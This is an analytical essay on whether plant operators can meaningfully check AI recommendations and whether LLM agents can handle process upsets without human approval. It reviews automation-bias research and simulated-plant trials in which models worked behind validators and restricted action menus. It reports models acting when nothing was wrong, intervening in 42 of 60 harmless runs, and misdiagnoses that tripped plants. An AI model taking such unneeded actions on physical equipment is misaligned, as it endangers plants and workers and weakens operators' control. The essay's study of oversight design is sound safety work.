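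An AI would not necessarily have done better at Texas City, because it would have received the same false level reading. It might have noticed that the readings were inconsistent. At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and about 4,100 leaving, so the tower should have been gaining about 660 barrels an hour, but the level reading fell. Finding that contradiction takes only a subtraction, though, and ordinary software could have done it and displayed the result.

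Some evidence also favours human control. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island could replace the lost water, but people had to work out that a valve had stuck and close the backup valve, which they did far more slowly than the crew at Davis-Besse. The commission noted that only equipment can respond fast enough to a large pipe break, while a slower accident may depend on people who understand the plant. It criticised the industry for studying large breaks thoroughly but leaving its operators unprepared for smaller ones.

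Accident reports also give a lopsided view of operators. Investigators write hundreds of pages about a crew that made a fault worse, but a crew that spots a bad reading and prevents a trip may leave only a line in the logbook. The three cases can show how human control fails, but not how often it fails or how many accidents it prevents.

Giving people final control is not enough when an action removes a protection, because an operator could still turn down emergency cooling on the basis of a misleading level reading. A safer rule would require any person or AI seeking to override a protection to have support from a measurement other than the one that prompted the request. At Three Mile Island, the falling pressure would have counted against cutting the emergency flow. In the example plant, an AI seeking to bypass the 105 °C trip because of a drifting sensor would have to check the safety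 system's own sensors, and the trip should stay in service if they were also reading high.

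## Can an operator catch a wrong recommendation in time?

The reactor keeps heating up while an operator checks the AI's advice against a second measurement. Requiring the operator to approve the AI's recommendations protects the plant only if the operator spots a wrong one in time to do something better.

### A 20-minute time budget

The deadline depends on the process safety time, the time between the dangerous failure and the harm. Suppose the reactor in the example plant loses part of its cooling water. This fault develops more slowly than the fouled jacket did, and the process safety time is 20 minutes. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for each step of the response.

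| Step | No AI | AI right, operator checks | AI right, no check | AI wrong, operator catches it and starts again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds after the failure | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator notices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI diagnoses | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator checks the AI's answer | – | 3 | – | 3 |
| Operator diagnoses | 8 | – | – | 8 |
| Operator decides | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator acts | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
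| Process responds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **19** | **16** | **13** | **24** |
| Time left | 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 too late |

The AI cuts diagnosis from eight minutes to two, but checking its answer takes another three. If the AI is wrong, an operator who catches the mistake and then diagnoses the fault from scratch finishes four minutes too late, whereas the same operator would have finished in time without the AI.

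An operator who catches a wrong recommendation also needs a default action to take instead, such as shutting off the feed. If the operator goes straight to that default after the check, the response takes 14 minutes. The plant loses some production but avoids the accident, and the operator can look for the cause afterwards.

The operator usually has less than the full process safety time. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, divides that time into the time to trip and the time left for the safety function to respond. If the reactor's safety system needs the last three minutes, it has to trip by minute 17. An operator working without AI would then be too late to prevent the trip. One who checked the AI's correct answer would prevent it with a minute to spare, but a single phone call during the check would use up that minute.

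### How many alarms can one operator handle?

The budget assumes the operator is dealing with only one alarm. Two widely used documents recommend limits on how many alarms a plant should send each operator. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. It classes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, gives a similar average for steady operation and classes more than 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as excessive. The operators at Milford Haven received alarms at two and a half times that rate.

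Even the acceptable average of six alarms an hour leaves little time for careful diagnosis. In the budget without AI, the operator spends 13 minutes noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting, so six such alarms would take 78 minutes. With the AI, they would take 48 minutes if the operator spends three minutes checking each recommendation, or 30 minutes with no check. The recommended rates work because most alarms need a much simpler response than this one.

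During an alarm flood, the operator has less than a minute per alarm, so they cannot spend three minutes checking each recommendation. An AI that groups the alarms and offers one diagnosis would help a lot, but this is also when its diagnosis would be hardest to check, because the operator would have to confirm that the AI had left nothing important out of the group.

### How much protection does an operator's response count for?

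Safety engineers are cautious about relying on operators even without AI. When they apply IEC 61511, they commonly estimate how often each independent safeguard fails and multiply the estimates. *Control systems*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a typical failure rate for operator action of 1 in 10 demands, and 1 in 100 at best. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company count an alarm and the operator's response to it as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. If the company claims a larger reduction, HSE classifies the arrangement as a safety instrumented system, and it must meet all the requirements for one.

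According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some practitioners give an alarm no credit for risk reduction, while others claim a factor of more than 10.

Suppose faults that could overheat the reactor happen once a year and the operator fails to correct one in ten, so the reactor reaches its trip once every ten years. If an AI helped the operator cut the failures to one in 100 faults, the reactor would reach its trip once every 100 years. But HSE notes that when a company claims the better figure for an operator, any supporting hardware or software also needs the required integrity. That would include the AI, and nobody has a convincing way to demonstrate this integrity for an LLM. The company could therefore use the AI but still claim only the factor of 10 in its safety case.

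### When approval comes too late

A checked approval takes 16 minutes in the example time budget. A plant can shorten this with an earlier alarm or a one-press button, but even if deciding and acting were instant, the response would still take 12 minutes. If a hazard develops in less than 12 minutes, the operator either approves the action without checking it or approves it too late.

Many hazards develop too fast for a person to approve the protective response in time. A turbine that loses its load, for example, can overspeed within seconds. Fixed logic already handles these cases, so adding an AI adviser does not change how they are handled.

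The difficult hazards take from a few minutes to about 15 minutes to develop. In that time an operator can approve the AI's recommendation but can't check whether it is right, so the approval looks more meaningful in the plant's records than it is. For these hazards, designers have to choose between an automatic response and a process that heats up more slowly, for instance because the vessel holds less reactant.

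### Why people accept wrong advice

Extra time doesn't guarantee that the operator will use it to check. Psychologists describe two related problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring a usually reliable machine too little, especially when the operator is busy with other work. Automation bias is the inadequate checking that the EU AI Act warns about. It can lead to errors of commission, such as cutting the cooling because the AI wrongly attributes a reading to a drifting sensor, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a slowly opening valve because the AI raised no alert.

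In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied students doing a simulated flying task with an automated aid. Some missed events that the aid failed to flag, and some followed a wrong prompt even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts are susceptible too, that simple practice does not cure complacency, and that working in a team does not prevent automation bias. Adding a second person to approve the AI's advice may therefore help less than it seems.

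The risk appears to depend on which part of the work the machine does. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. With more automation, people performed better while the machine worked, but worse when it failed, and they understood less about what was happening. The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. For a plant, this evidence favours an AI that explains what the readings mean over one that recommends a feed cut.

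Researchers dispute whether the result applies to control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning later tested different degrees of automation with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment did not test it properly. Most of the 18 earlier experiments used simplified tasks, so the boundary between analysis and action is a sensible warning for plant designers rather than an established law.

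*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a larger review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding the person tended to lower performance when the AI alone was better than the person, while adding the AI tended to raise it when the person alone was better. One reason may be that somebody who knows less than the AI is also poor at judging when to overrule it.

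Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, but trials with LLMs have since found similar problems in medicine. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group. The doctors' mistake was mostly ignoring good advice.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how wrong recommendations affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half received correct LLM recommendations for six cases, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. Both groups had AI help, so part of the gap may come from the second group missing correct advice on three cases, rather than from being misled. The course did not make the doctors reliable at catching errors, even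 though they had far more time per case than an operator facing a trip.

### Experiments in a simulated control room

The most detailed control-room evidence on AI advice comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu and colleagues divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups and analysed results from 87. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third had these alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both plus AI advice.

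The AI combined two models, neither of them an LLM. One modelled cause and effect to predict the next ten minutes, and the other had learned control by trial and error. The AI gave the volunteers a diagnosis of the failure, its possible consequences and recommended steps, sometimes before an alarm sounded. When a step required a setting, the recommendation included an exact value.

Every volunteer faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the volunteer had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the volunteer had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump's power. The third was the cooling-water fault with its flood of alarms.

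Amazu and colleagues report that, in the first two fault scenarios, volunteers who had the AI reacted and recovered faster than those with on-screen procedures alone, and set off fewer alarms. On average, they switched the nitrogen valve to manual control in 107 seconds instead of 276 in the first scenario, and in 63 seconds instead of 267 in the second. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

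The researchers estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the flood.

| Support in the alarm flood | Success, Bayesian network | Success, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

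The AI group ranks third in the Bayesian network and first in the logistic regression. The regression's ranking deserves less weight because it uses a single coefficient for all four groups, which favours a steady rise or fall from the first group to the last. The clearest result for the flood is that sorting the alarms by priority, without AI, significantly reduced the error rate compared with ordinary alarms.

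Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict from the control system's records which volunteers would fail. Their better model was right 89.5% of the time, although always guessing "success" would have been right about 72% of the time. The number of alarms and the scenario were the strongest predictors, while how quickly a volunteer first reacted had no predictive value. Faster first reactions, one of the main benefits of the AI in these experiments, are therefore weak evidence that the volunteers were safer.

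### What the volunteers looked at

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared the eye movements of 47 volunteers with and without the AI. During critical alarms, those who had it looked mostly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. Individuals varied widely. Some followed only the AI, some used only the procedures, and some used the procedures to check the AI.

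Checking the AI apparently took time. Volunteers who thought it important to validate the AI opened more of the plant's process displays and looked at them longer. One volunteer, who relied on the written procedures, reacted and recovered more slowly and set off more alarms than another who followed the AI closely. This compares only two people, but it is consistent with the time budget.

The evidence on awareness is less encouraging. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024), another paper on the experiment, warns in its abstract that operators may become less aware of the situation as they grow too dependent on the system. Volunteers with the AI scored lower on questions that researchers asked during the task, although the two groups rated their own awareness about equally afterwards. An operator who understands less of the situation but feels just as informed has no reason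 to check more carefully. Abbas and colleagues report in their abstract that awareness rose, but their detailed results also show it falling.

In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) found that, among 41 volunteers, those with the AI had smaller pupils during critical alarms. Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The researchers interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental load, which would be good if the AI removed unnecessary work. But Abbas and colleagues, who saw the same difference, say the task may have been less engaging as well as less demanding.

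These papers don't independently confirm each other because they describe overlapping data from one simulator. Most of the data came from chemical engineering students. Abbas and colleagues also mention an earlier nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which decision support reduced errors and decision time by 25% each. Experienced operators might check advice more skilfully than students, or they might have become used to trusting it.

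A more serious limit is that none of the formaldehyde papers tests whether people catch wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as ideal and measured how closely the volunteers followed them, so a volunteer who obeyed without thinking would have scored extremely well. The experiments are good evidence that correct advice speeds people up, but they don't show what would have happened if the AI had confused a failed valve with a failed nitrogen supply.

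### When a better AI makes the check worth less

How much an operator's check adds depends on how often the AI is wrong and how often the operator notices. Suppose a plant's first AI is wrong in 5% of its recommendations and the operator catches 60% of the errors. A newer model is wrong in only 1%, but the operator has come to trust it and catches only 20% of the errors. Over 1,000 recommendations, the operator catches 30 of the first AI's 50 errors and 2 of the newer model's 10. At three minutes per check, the operator spends 50 hours checking in each case.

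| | First AI | Newer AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the operator catches | 30 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 20 (2%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Time spent checking | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Checking time per error caught | 1 hour 40 minutes | 25 hours |

The plant is safer with the newer AI, because fewer than half as many errors get through. But the operator now catches 2 errors instead of 30. If the operator had stayed as alert as before, 4 errors would have got through instead of 8.

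Even people who are trying hard can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search images for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Detection may fall more steeply with a plant's AI, because the errors a better model still makes are likely to be subtle.

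Checking can also do harm, since operators sometimes reject good advice. Herrmann warns that too little trust in AI leads to inefficiency and too much can cause harm to people or equipment. Let $e$ be the AI's error rate, $d$ the share of errors the operator catches, and $r$ the share of correct recommendations the operator wrongly rejects. If following a wrong recommendation costs $L$ and rejecting a correct one costs $C$, the average value of a check, before counting the operator's time, is

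$$V = e\,d\,L - (1-e)\,r\,C$$

Suppose the operator wrongly rejects 1% of correct recommendations. With the first AI, the operator rejects about 10 good recommendations and catches 30 bad ones, so checking is worthwhile unless a wrong rejection does more than about three times as much harm as a wrong acceptance. With the newer AI, the operator rejects about 10 good recommendations and catches only 2 bad ones, so checking is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance does at least five times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

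Requiring an operator's approval certainly makes the plant safer when the AI recommends bypassing a trip, because keeping a trip in service needlessly does little harm, while removing it wrongly could destroy the reactor. When the AI recommends cutting feed during a real loss of cooling, the same requirement could make the plant less safe, because delaying the cut could do far more harm than cutting feed unnecessarily. A plant that requires the same approval for both actions misdirects its operators' attention.

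### Can the check be improved?

Showing the operator the AI's reasons is the most popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average to how well people and AI performed together. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation could similarly make an operator more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis of scale in the cooling jacket.

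Explanations can help when they make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when they let people detect a wrong answer much faster than they could by working through the maze. In a plant, the equivalent is a specific prediction the operator can test, such as "if the jacket is fouled, the cooling water should leave it cooler than usual". The operator could check that against one instrument in seconds instead of spending three minutes on the AI's whole argument.

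A second remedy is to have people form a judgement before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think, including a delay before the advice appeared. Together, these methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a plant that chooses software based on operators' preferences may choose the wrong design.

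In the 20-minute budget, an operator who finishes an eight-minute diagnosis before looking at the AI's two-minute answer gives up the time saved. But while the AI works, the operator could spend those two minutes looking at the trends and noting a likely cause. If the AI agrees, the check can be short. If it disagrees, the operator has already started the diagnosis, and the total may stay near the original 19 minutes instead of reaching 24.

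Practice is the third remedy, because skills can fade without it, as Bainbridge expected. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The fall happened within months, but the study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it.

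In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that 16 airline pilots could still handle the controls fairly well after long reliance on automation, but had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising failed instruments. If plant operators are similar, they need to practise diagnosing faults without the AI, and a weekly turn at adjusting valves by hand would not give them that practice. One simulated fault a month would give each operator 24 in two years, compared with about one in the earlier example, where the AI handled nearly everything.

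Operators can also practise catching the AI's errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to manage faults in a simulated life-support system with a diagnostic aid. Students who had seen the aid make a wrong diagnosis in training checked it more thoroughly later, but the training did not eliminate complacency. Warning students that the aid might fail was less effective than letting them experience a failure. Plants already run simulator exercises with broken pumps and valves, so adding a wrong recommendation to some of them would take little extra work.

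### Responsibility without control

When an operator approves a wrong recommendation without time to check it, the log will still contain the operator's name. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Three Mile Island is one of her cases, and the commission's refusal to accept operator error as the fundamental cause supports her reading.

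Her objection applies strongly to the one-press approval. This approval gives the plant a record of human control and lets the vendor argue that the customer made the decision, but it gives the operator a duty that nobody could perform in the time available.

Holding operators responsible may make them check more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But accountability helps only when operators are able to check the recommendation, and it doesn't give them more time to do so. An operator who fears blame may also follow the AI for self-protection, since rejecting correct advice looks worse afterwards than accepting bad advice that everyone else would have accepted.

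Another reply is that the law can make the company responsible instead, as Article 26 of the EU AI Act will once it applies. The article requires competence, training and authority, which would help an operator whose employer had provided none of these. But it does not mention time, which the operator in the example lacks.

The most convincing reply to Elish's criticism is to accept it and try to make the operator's control real. A company can put wrong recommendations into simulator exercises, with the usual number of other alarms, and count how many its operators reject before the deadline. If they catch most of them, it is fair to call their approval a safeguard and expect them to use it. If they catch only one in five, the company should move the protection into automatic equipment or slow the process down, and stop listing the operator's approval as a reason the AI is safe.

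## Can AI handle plant upsets without an operator?

If operators can't reliably check an AI's advice before the deadline, a plant could let the AI act by itself. The most direct evidence comes from an August 2026 study. Alhazmi let reasoning models, which are LLMs that work through a problem at length before answering, manage abnormal situations in a simulated chemical plant without anyone approving their actions. Alhazmi works for SABIC, a Saudi chemicals company that might well want to run its plants with fewer operators, but declared no competing interests and published the code.

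Some other industries already run equipment with nobody on hand for emergencies. Alhazmi points out that driverless metro trains can run this way because a train in trouble can stop. Stopping a chemical plant is costly and carries risks, so an AI that replaces the operator has to be able to keep the plant running.

### What the models could see and do

Alhazmi used the Tennessee Eastman process, the same simulated plant on which Kim tested LLM diagnosis. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a column that purifies the product). Basic control loops recalculate its valve settings every 36 seconds. The plant trips if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kPa (about 30 times atmospheric pressure), the reactor gets too hot, or any of three vessels gets too full or too empty.

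Software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times in a 48-hour run. Each time, the model received a summary of the information available to an operator, including the active alarms, recent trends and the time left before each measurement reached its limit. It could test an action on a simulator first. The simulator did not include the true disturbance, which an operator wouldn't know either.

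The model then chose one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action from this menu.

| Action | What the model could choose |
|---|---|
| Change a setpoint | Any of nine setpoints, within limits on its range and on the size of each move |
| Switch on a protection | Composition trims, which correct the mix of reactants, or override loops, which cut production as a limit gets close |
| Run a prepared procedure | Cut production by 25% or 50%, lower the pressure by a step, or hold the plant at its lowest stable rate |
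| Do nothing | Leave the plant to its control loops |
| Shut down | An orderly shutdown, which Alhazmi counted as a failure |

The menu had no option for moving a valve. A validator, a separate program that accepts or rejects proposals, checked each proposed action against fixed limits. For setpoint changes and newly activated protections, it also simulated the next six hours. The model could revise a rejected proposal once. Accepted actions took effect three minutes later.

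A similar arrangement in the example plant would let an AI cut the feed, start the spare water pump or begin a shutdown, but not move the cooling valve or change the 105 °C trip.

### One upset, from alarm to recovery

In one scenario, a change in the feed upset the balance of reactants and the reactor's pressure began to rise. The pressure alarm sounded 2.9 hours into the run, and the software queried Claude Sonnet 5, the study's main model. The model diagnosed a composition upset and proposed switching on the composition trims. The validator compared six simulated hours with and without the trims and accepted the proposal.

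The trims began to restore the mix of reactants. The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor's level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. Under basic control alone, the same disturbance tripped the plant at about six hours.

The alarm therefore came roughly three hours before the trip it warned of, whereas the operator in the earlier cooling example had five minutes. A person could have spent several minutes checking each of the AI's three actions and still approved them in time, so this scenario doesn't test AI when human approval is too slow.

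### How often did the plant keep running?

Alhazmi wrote 13 scenarios and ran each three times with different measurement noise, for 39 runs per controller. Basic control could handle five of the scenarios by itself. In another five, the reactor's pressure rose under basic control until the plant tripped. The last three required a change in the product's composition that basic control could not make.

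| Who or what supervised the plant | Runs within limits, out of 39 | Trips | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 | 15 | – |
| Engineered advanced control | 39 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 0 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 1 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 2 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 0 | $0.07 |

The plant tripped in three of the 156 runs the models supervised. The models come from three developers and differ more than thirtyfold in cost, so the result doesn't depend on one unusually good model.

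The comparison with basic control is less impressive than it looks. The engineered advanced control, a published design for this plant, includes the composition trims and the override loops. Alhazmi switched both off to make the basic version, then let the models control the switches. A real plant with these protections would probably leave them on.

Claude Sonnet 5 was also more cautious than the engineered control. In the dangerous upsets it kept peak pressure slightly lower, at 2,774 kPa on average instead of 2,797, but it ran one of the reactant feeds about 19% lower, which would reduce a plant's production.

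The number of runs is too small to show that the model is very reliable. It came through all 15 runs in which basic control trips, but a supervisor that failed in a share $p$ of such upsets could also do this by luck. The chance of that falls to 5% when

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 18\%$$

So 15 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. HSE's usual figure for an operator responding to an alarm is 1 failure in 10. It would take 29 failure-free runs to show with the same confidence that an AI does at least that well, and 299 to show a failure rate of 1 in 100 or lower. These figures are based on a different upset in each run, but Alhazmi repeated five upsets with different noise.

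When Alhazmi called for a new product composition with a lower share of one product, the main model did nothing in all three runs, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary given to the model listed the target and the measurement but not the difference between them. After Alhazmi added that number, the model corrected the product every time. By choosing what to include in such a summary, engineers therefore decide, perhaps without noticing, which problems the AI will act on.

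### The three trips

Claude Sonnet 5 caused one trip when it ran with low reasoning effort and made the sticking-valve misdiagnosis described earlier. It switched on the override loops instead of the composition trims, and the stripper slowly filled until the plant tripped at 11.6 hours. With high effort, the same model chose the trims and predicted that they would temporarily disturb the vessel levels, so it cut production in stages to leave room for the level changes.

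GLM-5.2 tripped a plant that had no serious problem. The feed composition was varying randomly, which basic control can handle, and the pressure was normal. The model diagnosed several faults at once, switched on both protections, cut production and moved setpoints. These actions drained the stripper until the plant tripped at 16.5 hours.

In GLM-5.2's other trip, the model first correctly diagnosed a composition upset and switched on the trims, but later misdiagnosed the upset as a lost feed. The setpoint changes it made in response overfilled the stripper.

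All three trips happened at the stripper, and the validator had accepted every action that led to them. It checked each action separately, over six hours, but the trips resulted from the combined effect of the series. An operator watching the stripper's level over those hours might have noticed the trend, although nobody tested this.

### Acting when nothing is wrong

GLM-5.2's needless intervention had an unusually severe result, but needless interventions were common. Across the four set-ups, there were 60 runs in which the right response was to do nothing, and the model intervened in 42 of them. Only one of these interventions led to a trip. Alhazmi reads this as evidence that unnecessary action is usually harmless.

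That is fair for a single disturbance, but harmless disturbances are much more common than dangerous ones in a working plant. Across the four set-ups, the AI tripped the plant in one of 60 harmless disturbances and prevented at least 58 of the 60 trips that basic control would have allowed. At those rates, a plant with more than about 60 harmless disturbances for every dangerous one would have more trips with the AI than without it. One trip is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and the main model caused none. But the calculation shows why a test made up mostly of dangerous disturbances can overrate an AI that acts too readily.

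Other trials have found the same tendency. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) told LLM agents which fault had occurred in a simulated set of mixing tanks and had them recover the system. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. GPT-4o-mini never left out a necessary action but failed by doing too much, such as switching on the main pump when that pump was faulty, or sending liquid through a bypass when the normal route still worked.

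### Would simple rules have done as well?

Alhazmi also tested a rule table, a short script that reacts to alarms without AI. It cuts production when pressure becomes critical, switches on available protections when an alarm persists, and adjusts the matching setpoint when a level alarm sounds. Alhazmi wrote it from general alarm-response practice before the main experiment and did not tune it to the scenarios. The rule table kept the plant within limits as often as the main model did.

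The rule table named the cause in only 2 of the 15 dangerous runs, while the main model named it in all 15. This gap is less striking because the rule table wasn't designed to diagnose causes, and because Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave it at any point in a run, even if it also gave others. Someone who guessed at random from the 12 labels on each of 12 calls would name the right one at least once about 65% of the time. Getting all 15 right is still far better than chance, but Alhazmi reports that accuracy was consistently lower when only the final diagnosis counted.

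Alhazmi accepts that the demonstrated benefit of the model's reasoning is in diagnosis, because switching on the two protections solves the dangerous scenarios whatever the cause. An AI can diagnose faults without any authority over the plant, as Khan and colleagues' FaultExplainer does. Acting on the plant did need authority, but a few fixed rules could do that part of the job.

Diagnosis would matter more in a plant with many possible remedies. If a plant had 20 protections and some of them conflicted, switching everything on would no longer work, and a rule table would need a rule for each combination of symptoms. Claude Sonnet 5's low-effort trip hints at this, because a wrong diagnosis led the model to choose the wrong protection. Alhazmi's scenarios don't test this further.

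### What happened without the validator?

To test whether the models did well only because the validator rejected their bad proposals, Alhazmi repeated the main model's 39 runs twice, once without the six-hour simulation check and once with no validator at all. The plant stayed within limits in every run.

In the main model's original runs, the validator rejected only three proposals, all at or just beyond a fixed limit, and the simulation check rejected none. Alhazmi concludes that the good decisions came from the model itself and that the validator serves as an independent backup.

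The conclusion holds for the main model but may not extend to the others, because Alhazmi did not run them without the validator. It rejected 10 proposals from Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort, 13 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 27 from GLM-5.2. Every run also restricted the model to the menu of actions, so even without the validator, the main model couldn't command a valve or change a trip limit.

### Earlier trials and a second simulated plant

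A year earlier, LLMs had done poorly at a much simpler task. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used them to keep the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a set value while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average error was about 1.0 degree, compared with 0.8 for an ordinary feedback controller. The gap was wider in simulation, at 0.6 degrees compared with 0.2.

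The model took 34 seconds on average to decide. The heaters stayed on while it did so, and its temperature readings went out of date. Some models also got basic physics wrong. One model gave both heaters the same power although one heater was already hotter, and another did not account for heat lost to the room. Vyas and Mercangöz suggested that such agents start as advisers on non-critical matters before anyone trusts them to act.

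These models are now very old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes in physics. But part of the improvement since then comes from giving the LLM a different job. Alhazmi's models only chose targets every few hours, while control loops that respond in seconds did the rest, including holding temperatures.

There seems to be no published replication or critique of Alhazmi's study yet. The closest to a second test is OperAItor, in which Vyas and Mercangöz gave smaller LLMs control over the setpoints and spare pumps of their simulated plant. They wrote 20 scenarios with up to three faults at once. The plant stopped in 18 of them without an LLM agent and in 5 to 15 with one, depending on the model and on how software checked its proposals.

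The agents usually coped with a failed pump, because starting the spare solved the problem. They did much worse when the remedy was less obvious. In one run, a drum that collects condensed product was leaking, and the agent lowered its level setpoint, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped at minute 23 instead of minute 46. In some repeated trials, two models kept recommending a higher flow out of a drum that was running empty, even when their instructions included the relevant information about its level.

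Four of the scenarios involved a condenser that had lost most of its cooling. Vyas and Mercangöz searched the single actions available to an agent and found none that would have kept the plant within limits. A combination of actions might have worked, but the equipment and the agent's permissions were probably the constraint, and a better model would not have changed either.

OperAItor's results are also weak evidence of whether the agent can respond in time, because the simulated clock stopped while it was deciding. In the fastest scenario, the plant stopped about seven minutes after the fault began. The slowest set-up averaged almost seven minutes per decision, so with the clock running it would have had practically no time left to act.

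### What nobody has tested

None of these studies put an LLM in charge of an upset in a real chemical plant. Alhazmi notes that no published study has measured how much performance an LLM loses when this kind of control moves from simulation to real equipment. In the closest physical trial, which was on a much smaller scale, Liu and colleagues' agents wrote control software for a conveyor and robot arm that sort blocks. The system worked, but setting it up exposed weak diagnostic reasoning and weak checking of what the machinery physically did.

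Alhazmi did not compare the models with human operators either, so it is unknown whether a trained crew would also achieve 39 out of 39. Such a comparison is feasible. Ung (2025) built an open simulator, PER4Mance, on the Tennessee Eastman process to study how operators perform with AI diagnosis during alarm floods, including when the AI is wrong.

The instruments in Alhazmi's runs were noisy, but he added no sensor or valve faults. False readings played a large part in the accidents at Texas City, Three Mile Island and Milford Haven. A model that reasons well from correct readings may reason just as fluently from a wrong level reading, and a simulator that starts from the same reading would not expose the mistake. OperAItor does include a pressure sensor that reads too low, but the safety system in its simulation uses the true pressure.

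The Tennessee Eastman process is also famous. Engineers published it in 1993, and the control design Alhazmi used as his standard dates from 1996. The prompt left that design out, but the models' training data may have covered the plant's typical disturbances and their remedies. It would cover less about an operator's own plant, with its undocumented repairs and unusual behavior.

Above all, every dangerous upset in the study had a prepared remedy. Alhazmi says that upsets that no existing protection or procedure covers would be a harder test.

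### Does every decision still need a person?

Alhazmi argues, with good reason, that the results contradict the objection that LLMs are too variable for this work. The models varied from run to run but still kept the plant within limits in 153 of 156 runs. When they failed, the protective system shut the plant down as designed, though this interrupted production. The models also prevented most of the trips that basic control would have allowed, which would have reduced how often the plant relied on its last protections.

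Human approval has limits too, because an operator who approves an AI's action without time to check it adds almost nothing. The randomness of LLMs is no longer a good enough reason to require a person to approve every setpoint change.

Sceptics can reply that the study automated the easier part of the operator's job. Every upset in its benchmark had a ready-made remedy, so it contained none of the hard cases that Bainbridge said automation leaves to people. OperAItor's condenser failures give some idea of these cases, because none of the permitted single actions helped. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) presents LLM agents that plan and run production tasks, but lists the need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions among their limitations.

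The rule table acted without a person's approval and did as well as the best model, so the study is good evidence that slow upsets with known remedies don't need an operator to approve each step. It is much weaker evidence that an LLM should act instead. A plant that wanted to automate its response to these upsets could use fixed rules, which engineers can test exhaustively, and have the LLM explain the cause to the operator.

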